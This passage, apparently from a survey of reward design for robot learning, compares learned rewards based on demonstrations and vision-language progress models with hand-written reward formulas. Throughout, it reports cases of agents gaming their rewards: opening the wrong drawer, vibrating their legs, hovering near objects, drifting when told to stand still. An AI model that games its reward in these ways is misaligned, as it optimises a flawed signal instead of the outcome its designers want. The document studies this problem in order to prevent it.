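The reward formula itself could be gamed, because SOLE-R1 gives the agent its clipped progress estimate at every step instead of the change in that estimate. In a hypothetical 20-step attempt, an agent that reaches a near miss after two steps and stays there at 60 collects 18 × 60 = 1,080. An agent that averages 35 for 15 steps and then finishes, with five steps at 100, collects 1,025. If the reward were the change in progress, the near miss would receive a total of 60 and the success 100. Schroeder and colleagues tested a reward based on changes but found the simpler version sufficient.

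### Correcting a general model with a few demonstrations

*From Demonstrations to Rewards* also starts with a general model, a version of Qwen3-VL that outputs 1 if the task is complete and 0 if it isn't. The nut-assembly run described earlier, in which the reward rose but the agent never succeeded, had the same result in all five repetitions. The model's errors on demonstrations make this less surprising. It judged 5.3% of unfinished clips complete, but only 0.6% of finished ones. An agent was therefore more likely to receive a reward before placing the nut than after. The run also computed a reward at every step, so false rewards could accumulate. The paper's main experiments compute only one, at the end of each attempt.

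The paper's remedy, Demo2Reward, rewrites the model's instruction and leaves the model unchanged. It needs three demonstrations per task in simulation and ten on a real robot. It cuts each demonstration into clips that all start at the first frame, with each clip one frame longer than the one before. A demonstration with 100 frames gives 100 clips, most of which end before the task is complete. A person or the simulator labels whether the task is complete at the end of each clip.

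A second model receives the current instruction, its error rates and five clips that the first model judged wrongly. It proposes a new instruction, which the program keeps if it improves this score:

(share of unfinished clips rejected) + 0.01 × (share of finished clips accepted)

The program does this 100 times in each of ten runs and keeps the best instruction overall. Because the weight is small, false positives lower the score far more than missed successes do. In a task in which a robot puts a can into a container, the original instruction scored 0.739 + 0.01 = 0.749, and the best instruction scored 1.007. An instruction that rejects everything would score 1.00, and the researchers found that a run rarely recovers once it reaches one, which is one reason they used ten runs.

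| Task | Unfinished clips accepted, before → after | Finished clips missed, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Put the can in its container | 26.1% → 0% | 0% → 31.2% |
| Put the nut on the peg | 5.3% → 0% | 99.4% → 85.1% |
| Pull a box with a stick | 0% → 0% | 100% → 58.7% |
| Put the square nut on the square peg | 1.4% → 0% | 66.7% → 93.3% |

The 0% figures come from the same demonstrations that the program used to choose the instructions. Neighbouring clips are nearly identical, so hundreds of clips from three demonstrations amount to little more than three examples. Every unfinished clip is the start of a successful demonstration, so the method, like RoboReward's shortened videos, never tests the model on a failure that looks like a success.

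Some of the new instructions include accidental details. In the stick task, the instruction describes the blue stick as red, apparently because that suits how the model interprets the images. Two of the three instructions for closing a box require the robot to lift the box off the table, which isn't part of the task. Agents trained on different versions of the box instruction still had similar success rates.

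The corrected rewards generally worked better in training. In Meta-World, they raised success by up to 40%, and on one task agents came close to the level reached with true rewards. On a real robot that had to put a lid on a pot, success after about 100 attempts was 20% higher than with the original instruction and about as high as with the true reward. This true reward measures the position of the robot's hand, not the lid, so a robot that dropped the lid on the way could have counted as successful.

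### The cost of missed successes

The new instructions missed more finished clips in two tasks, the can and the square nut, which makes these tasks good tests of whether stricter instructions help. Agents did better on both, even though the instruction for the square nut missed 93.3% of finished clips. This agrees with Huang and colleagues' finding that false rewards do more harm than missing ones. The miss rate may also have been lower in training, because the model judged only whole attempts there, whereas many of the finished clips end just after the task is complete.

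These agents could tolerate missed rewards because they also had demonstrations to learn from. If an agent without demonstrations succeeds by luck once in 1,000 attempts and the reward recognises 6.7% of successes, it will need about 15,000 attempts on average to get its first reward. SOLE-R1's failed runs show a milder form of this problem. Its cautious estimates made gaming less common, but some agents kept hovering near an object or tapping a handle because nothing they tried raised the reward enough to learn from.

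## Direct comparisons with hand-written rewards

Agents can game every type of demonstration-matching reward described so far, but they also game hand-written rewards. To choose between the two, a designer needs to know which goes wrong more often on the same task, and few experiments measure that.

The argument for demonstrations is that they include requirements people forget to write down. Someone who rewards a walking robot only for its speed soon finds that they also have to penalise bouncing, tilting, jerky movements and excessive force. A recording of a walking animal meets these requirements, along with others that nobody would have listed. It also narrows the search, because an agent that has to resemble the recording loses reward for nearly all of the many odd ways to cover ground. Laidlaw and colleagues' theorem supports this, because it limits how much true reward an agent can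 lose while it stays close to ordinary behaviour.

The case against demonstrations is that the reward can omit a requirement that the recording shows, because the reward depends only on what the chosen features or the learned model detect. Anyone who reads a hand-written formula can notice that it has no term for the cup. Nobody can check a network with billions of parameters by reading it, and such a network may score most recordings correctly and still confuse one drawer with another. On this view, demonstrations leave a loophole that people are less likely to notice. A cap on the reward for a perfect match doesn't close it, because a failure can still score as high as a success.

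### Progress models against an exact check

*CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested Robometer and RoboReward, the progress models built by other researchers and trained on robot recordings. A simulated robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 mm, with the upper drawer already partly open. The study counted a wrong-object failure when the robot failed the task and pulled the upper drawer out more than 20 mm further.

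The first starting policy had learned from demonstrations and had never trained on a reward. It succeeded in 17.2% of attempts, and 14.1% were wrong-object failures. Each training run then consisted of 5,040 attempts with one of these rewards:

- Robometer's estimate of the probability of success, from eight images and the instruction "open the middle drawer".
- The score from RoboReward's larger version for the same images, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1.
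- Robometer's published recipe, which rewards estimated progress at every step and ends the attempt once the estimated probability of success exceeds 0.6.
- Completion, which is the final opening of the middle drawer divided by 54 mm, up to a maximum of 1. The simulator measures this exactly.

The table gives the changes over 512 test attempts per policy, in percentage points with 95% intervals:

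| Reward | Runs | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 5 | +10.2 ± 3.4 | +10.9 ± 3.6 |
| RoboReward | 3 | +5.9 ± 4.7 | +11.6 ± 3.8 |
| Robometer's recipe | 3 | +5.7 ± 3.2 | +11.1 ± 3.4 |
| Completion | 5 | +13.9 ± 4.4 | +1.6 ± 3.6 |

Judged by success rate alone, all four rewards appeared to work. Luo and colleagues repeated the main comparison with three more runs per reward. Across all eight runs per reward, the rate of wrong-object failures was 8.3 ± 3.3 points higher with Robometer than with the completion reward. With a different starting policy and drawer layout, the difference was 5.3 ± 2.8 points. That second policy had already trained on both progress models, so the first comparison is the cleaner test.

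Robometer's scores for the starting policy's attempts explain the result. Successes averaged 0.64 and wrong-object failures 0.61, compared with 0.32 for all attempts. A robot that opened the wrong drawer therefore received nearly as much reward as one that succeeded, which is gaming as defined here. A standard accuracy test would not have revealed this, because other failures, which are easy to recognise, made up 83% of the total. Robometer ranked a random success above a random failure 85% of the time, but above a random wrong-object failure only 54% of the time.

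Luo and colleagues also show why success and failure can rise together. Suppose training maximises the reward minus a penalty, with weight β, for departing from the starting policy. The best policy then produces each attempt τ with probability

π(τ) ∝ π₀(τ) · exp(r(τ) / β)

where π₀ is the starting policy and r is the reward. For weak optimisation, an outcome becomes more frequent if its average reward is above the overall average. It doesn't have to score higher than success.

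As an illustration, suppose β is 0.5 (an invented value) and each attempt gets the average score of its group, which is about 0.18 for the other failures. The formula then multiplies the share of successes by 3.6, wrong-object failures by 3.4 and other failures by 1.4. After rescaling, successes rise from 17% to 30% and wrong-object failures from 14% to 23%. Training on Robometer actually produced about 27% successes and 25% wrong-object failures.

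Robometer distinguished opening a drawer from an unrelated task but did not correctly identify which drawer the instruction meant. When Luo and colleagues rescored the same images with the instruction "pick up the cup", all scores fell close to zero. When the instruction asked for the top drawer, attempts that had opened the middle drawer still scored higher (0.75) than those that had opened the top one (0.60).

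The policies behaved similarly on a real robot arm. Luo and colleagues ran three trained policies per reward for 40 trials each, without further training:

| Policy | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on completion | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Trained on Robometer with other objects reset | 18.3% | 10.8% |

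The difference in wrong-object failures between Robometer and completion was 14.2 points, with an interval from 4.2 to 25.0.

The last row shows their remedy. After each simulated attempt, the program puts every object that the instruction doesn't name back where it started, renders the images again and has Robometer score the new images. Opening the upper drawer then doesn't show in the images. In simulation, this reward increased success by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by only 1.9, about the same as the completion reward. Rendering the images again without moving anything back didn't help. Neither did a simpler rule that gave zero reward whenever another object moved, because successful robots also nudge the other drawers.

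Resetting objects requires a simulator during training. Luo and colleagues also fitted a small success classifier to 384 labelled attempts. With the second starting policy, multiplying Robometer's score by the classifier's raised success by 15.5 points and barely changed wrong-object failures. But the classifier alone did just as well, so Robometer added no measurable benefit.

They also propose a check before training, which compares the average score of wrong-object failures with that of the attempts they would displace. In a second task, the robot had to stack a red cube with a similar decoy nearby, and they predicted which of three arrangements would go wrong. Training on Robometer raised the share of decoy stacks from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and lowered it to zero in the other two. The check was right in all nine of their studies, and they made seven of those predictions before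 training. It needs only 120 to 512 labelled attempts, but someone has to know which failure to look for.

The completion reward is an unusually good hand-written reward because it measures the quantity that defines success. A real robot may have no sensor in the drawer, and for many tasks, such as folding a shirt neatly, no single measurement would be enough. The experiment therefore shows that the progress models did worse than an exact formula, but they might still do better than the formula an engineer could write for a robot with only a camera. Even the exact formula ignored the upper drawer. After training on this formula, the share of attempts that pulled the upper drawer further out, including successful ones, rose by about 5 points.

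### A dog's gait as part of the reward

*Adversarial Motion Priors Make Good Substitutes for Complex Reward Functions* (Escontrela, Peng and colleagues, 2022) provides evidence for the other side. An adversarial motion prior is the kind of style discriminator that Peng and colleagues used alongside a task reward for animated characters. Escontrela and colleagues applied one to a real four-legged robot, the A1.

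The task was to follow commands for speed and turning. Agents rewarded only for this learned to vibrate their legs at high speed and slam their feet into the ground. That works in simulation, where the physics of contact is inaccurate, but it could damage a real robot. Engineers usually add penalties to discourage such behavior. The hand-written reward in this comparison, from earlier work by other researchers, has 13 such style terms.

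Escontrela and colleagues replaced those terms with 4.5 seconds of motion recorded from a German Shepherd and converted to the robot's proportions. The discriminator receives two successive states and learns to output 1 for the dog and −1 for the robot. Its output D becomes a style reward, which they add to the task reward:

r_style = max(0, 1 − 0.25 (D − 1)²)

r = 0.35 r_task + 0.65 r_style

The style reward is 1 when D = 1, 0.75 when D = 0 and 0 when D = −1.

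They measured energy use by the cost of transport, which is power divided by weight times speed. Each cell gives the speed the robot reached in simulation, then this cost:

| Commanded speed | Task reward only | With 13 style terms | With dog recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 m/s | 0.42 m/s, 14.03 | 0.41 m/s, 1.54 | 0.36 m/s, 1.07 |
| 0.8 m/s | 0.82 m/s, 8.00 | 0.88 m/s, 1.37 | 0.77 m/s, 0.93 |
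| 1.2 m/s | 1.22 m/s, 6.05 | 1.28 m/s, 1.40 | 1.11 m/s, 1.02 |
| 1.6 m/s | 1.61 m/s, 5.18 | 1.67 m/s, 1.41 | 1.52 m/s, 1.12 |

The vibrating robot followed the speed commands best, with an average error of about 0.02 m/s, compared with 0.06 m/s for both alternatives. Its motion satisfied the reward formula but was not what anyone wanted. The robot trained with recordings was 21–32% more efficient than the one trained with hand-written style terms, and about as accurate. On the real A1, the policy trained with recordings switched from a pace to a canter when the commanded speed rose from 1 to 2 m/s.

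Escontrela and colleagues attribute the efficiency to the dog, whose gaits evolved to save energy. This is plausible, but they didn't test it with recordings of a less efficient animal. The hand-written terms weren't designed mainly to save energy, so a reward with a stronger energy penalty might have closed part of the gap.

The speed term is essential to this result. In a hypothetical case where the task reward counts only forward speed, a robot that moves exactly like the dog but 1 m/s too slowly receives 0.65 + 0.35 × e⁻¹ = 0.78. A vibrating robot at exactly the right speed receives 0.35 if D is −1. A robot can therefore earn a high reward by matching the dog's style without following its speed command. It still gains another 0.22 by reaching the right speed, and in the experiment the robots stayed within 0.09 m/s of it.

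Bora counts the method among the foundations of current humanoid training, and *Towards Adaptive Humanoid Control* and *Learning Context-Aware Motion Priors* have both since used it. But using the method doesn't replicate the original comparison. A proper replication would have to compare the recordings with hand-written style terms again.

### How hand-written rewards go wrong

Vibrating legs are one example of a common problem. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote nine flawed rewards for four simulated settings: road traffic, the response to COVID, insulin doses for a diabetic patient, and the Atari game *Riverraid*. They compared each flawed reward with a true reward that agents never received. Five of the nine led to policies with low true reward.

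In four of the five cases, behaviour changed abruptly as the networks grew. For example, only the larger networks blocked on-ramps to raise average speed, as agents did in Laidlaw and colleagues' traffic simulation. In the COVID setting, where the reward left out political cost, the larger network imposed restrictions before any visible signs of infection. This kept hospital use and the average level of restrictions low but would have been unpopular.

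Longer training could have the same effect. In *Riverraid*, one flawed reward gave too little weight to smooth flying. As agents trained on it, the true reward rose and then fell, although Pan and colleagues don't list this flawed reward among the five. Most of the flawed rewards correlated positively with the true one, even when agents hacked them.

Pan and colleagues designed all nine rewards to be flawed, so five out of nine isn't an estimate of how often hand-written rewards fail. Some of the true rewards are also debatable. For the diabetic patient, the true reward was the expected cost of treatment, so an agent that used more insulin to reduce the risk of a medical emergency counted as misaligned.

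*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) studied people who were trying to get the reward right. Of the 24 experts surveyed, 92% had designed their latest reward by trial and error. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) found that researchers also used trial and error in all eight driving projects for which they described their process.

Booth and colleagues then gave 30 experts a tiny grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent should avoid hunger for as many of its 200 steps as possible. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step. The experts chose a learning algorithm, its settings and a reward for each combination of hunger and thirst. Fifty-three percent of the experts wrote a reward whose best policy differed from what they wanted.

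The most common way of thinking about the problem contributed to this. Experts tended to rate how good each situation was, whereas the agent maximises a total. Suppose an expert gives 1 for not being hungry, 0.9 for being hungry but not thirsty, and 0 for being both. The order is sensible. An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking then earns at least 0.8 per step. An agent that does the task might eat for ten steps, walk thirsty to the water for six steps and walk back for another six. It averages (10 + 0 + 5.4) / 22 = 0.70, so the agent does better if it never eats. (The numbers are invented.)

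In addition, 68% of the experts overfitted their reward to their chosen algorithm or settings. In a separate experiment with 5,196 possible rewards for this kind of world, rankings under one set of conditions were largely unrelated to rankings under another. A hand-written reward can thus win a comparison because its author tuned it to the algorithm in use.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares several methods in which a language model writes reward code, trains a policy and revises the code based on the results. The paper also examines the hand-written rewards that benchmarks use to score the resulting policies. On HumanoidBench, a set of tasks for a simulated humanoid, nine of 67 trained policies scored above 75% of the reference reward, and two of the researchers rated all nine as unnatural. The researchers also scripted one robot to hop while facing backwards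 and another to rock in place. Both earned comparable scores for walking or crawling, though neither robot walked or crawled normally.

In another benchmark, a robot scored well at scratching a patient's itch, but at one point it pressed on the arm with more than 3,000 newtons, about the weight of 300 kg. The two raters often disagreed about naturalness on other tasks and weren't independent of the project, but the size of the force doesn't depend on their judgement.

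Hand-written rewards and tracking rewards share some flaws because they use the same formulas. Bora rewarded a robot for following a speed command with exp(−e² / σ²), a formula also used in tracking rewards, where e is the speed error and σ was set to 0.5 m/s. When the command was to stand still, the robot crept forward. At 0.2 m/s it still received 85% of the maximum reward, and the curve is so flat near zero that even a slight benefit, such as easier balance, outweighs the loss. Adding a penalty proportional to speed reduced the drift to 0.01–0.04 m/s. A tracking reward could let a robot drift from its reference motion in the same way.

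### Why the results point in different directions

Luo and colleagues used a learned model for the whole reward, whereas Escontrela and colleagues used dog recordings only to reward style and measured speed separately. The recordings didn't show where the robot should go, so without the speed term it would not have been rewarded for following its commands. If Luo and colleagues had used the progress model only to score how smoothly the arm moved, and had measured the drawer in the simulator, opening the wrong drawer would have earned much less.

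The hand-written rewards also differed in quality. The completion reward was almost identical to the definition of success, so a learned reward could at best match it. The speed reward left out nearly everything that makes a gait usable, so almost any sensible addition would have helped. The fairest comparison is between the dog recordings and the 13 style terms, because both served the same purpose. The recordings did better on energy but not on accuracy.

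The length of training also matters, but it can't explain the difference alone. In the experiment that began with the second policy, wrong-object failures under Robometer had risen by 0.7 points a quarter of the way through training and by 3.8 points at the end, while success was still rising too. Escontrela and colleagues trained for 4 billion steps, equivalent to 4.2 years of simulated walking, and report no comparable failure. Their discriminator kept learning from the robot's behaviour, while Robometer stayed fixed.

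Harder optimisation against Robometer eventually reduced success. In another set of runs, Luo and colleagues kept the policy fixed and trained only the choice among 24 noise patterns, each of which makes the policy move differently. With so few options, training could concentrate on the highest-scoring patterns. Over two runs with a total of 128 test attempts, successes fell from 22 to 8 and wrong-object failures rose from 22 to 107. The completion reward produced 112 successes in the same number of attempts.

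These experiments also weaken the argument that ordinary behaviour is safe. In the main drawer experiment, policies trained on Robometer and on completion ended up about equally far from the starting policy, which had learned from demonstrations, but only those trained on Robometer opened the wrong drawer much more often. Pan and colleagues found something similar when they tried to detect hacking by measuring how far a policy's choices departed from those of a trusted one. Each of their detectors did well on some tasks, but on at least one task it ranked a bad policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one less than 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

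### What a fair test would look like

A fair test would use the same tasks, robots and starting policies for every reward, and an exact measure of success that no agent or designer could use during development. It would need at least four groups:

| Group | Reward |
|---|---|
| Hand-written | A formula over quantities the real robot could measure |
| Demonstrations | Resemblance to recordings, or a model trained on them |
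| Both | The hand-written task formula, with demonstrations for style |
| Exact check | The hidden measure of success |

The exact check would show how much of any failure comes from the learning algorithm. The hand-written group must not receive the drawer's true position if the real robot would have to estimate it from images. All groups should be able to start attempts from poses in the recordings, as Escontrela and colleagues did with the dog data, because this can make learning easier with any reward.

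Equal design effort is harder to arrange. Both sides need the same budget of working hours and trial runs, and it has to cover recording demonstrations and choosing cameras, features and weights. Training a general progress model also takes a lot of resources, but the share per task may be small if people use the model for thousands of tasks. Researchers should therefore report the total effort with and without that training. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* is a useful precedent because it gives methods equal budgets for training policies and rechecks the results without the tasks used to develop its own method.

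When a comparison uses only one engineer's formula, the result may reflect that engineer's choices as much as hand-written rewards in general. Booth and colleagues' results suggest recruiting many designers for each group and testing every reward with several learning algorithms, including some that its designer didn't use.

Optimisation should also be equal, with the same number of attempts for every group. The researchers should report how far each policy moved from its starting point, since the same number of attempts can change one policy much more than another. They should continue training well after success levels off, and decide in advance which versions of each policy to test instead of picking the most successful one afterwards, as was done in the RoboCLIP experiments.

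The tasks need wrong outcomes that could be mistaken for success, such as opening a second drawer, picking up a similar cube or using a grip that only looks secure. To compare rewards on different scales, researchers could score the same set of successful attempts with every reward and take the median score for each. A failed attempt would count as gaming if it scored at least the median for its reward. Suppose one reward produces 60 successes and 30 such failures in 100 attempts, while another produces 50 successes and two such failures. The first has a higher success rate but 15 times as much gaming, so reporting only one of these numbers would be misleading.

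Independent raters who don't know which reward produced a video should judge whether the movement is acceptable. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a way to measure how well a reward agrees with a person's preferences between different kinds of behaviour, which could reveal problems before training. According to the paper, the measure is unreliable if people's stated preferences don't reflect what they want.

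Such a test would have to be large. With three trained policies and 120 robot trials per reward, Luo and colleagues could measure the difference in wrong-object failures only to within about 10 points. Halving that margin would take roughly four times as many policies and trials. Simulation makes this many trials practical, but robot trials are still necessary because a simulator's errors can create loopholes, as happened with the vibrating legs.
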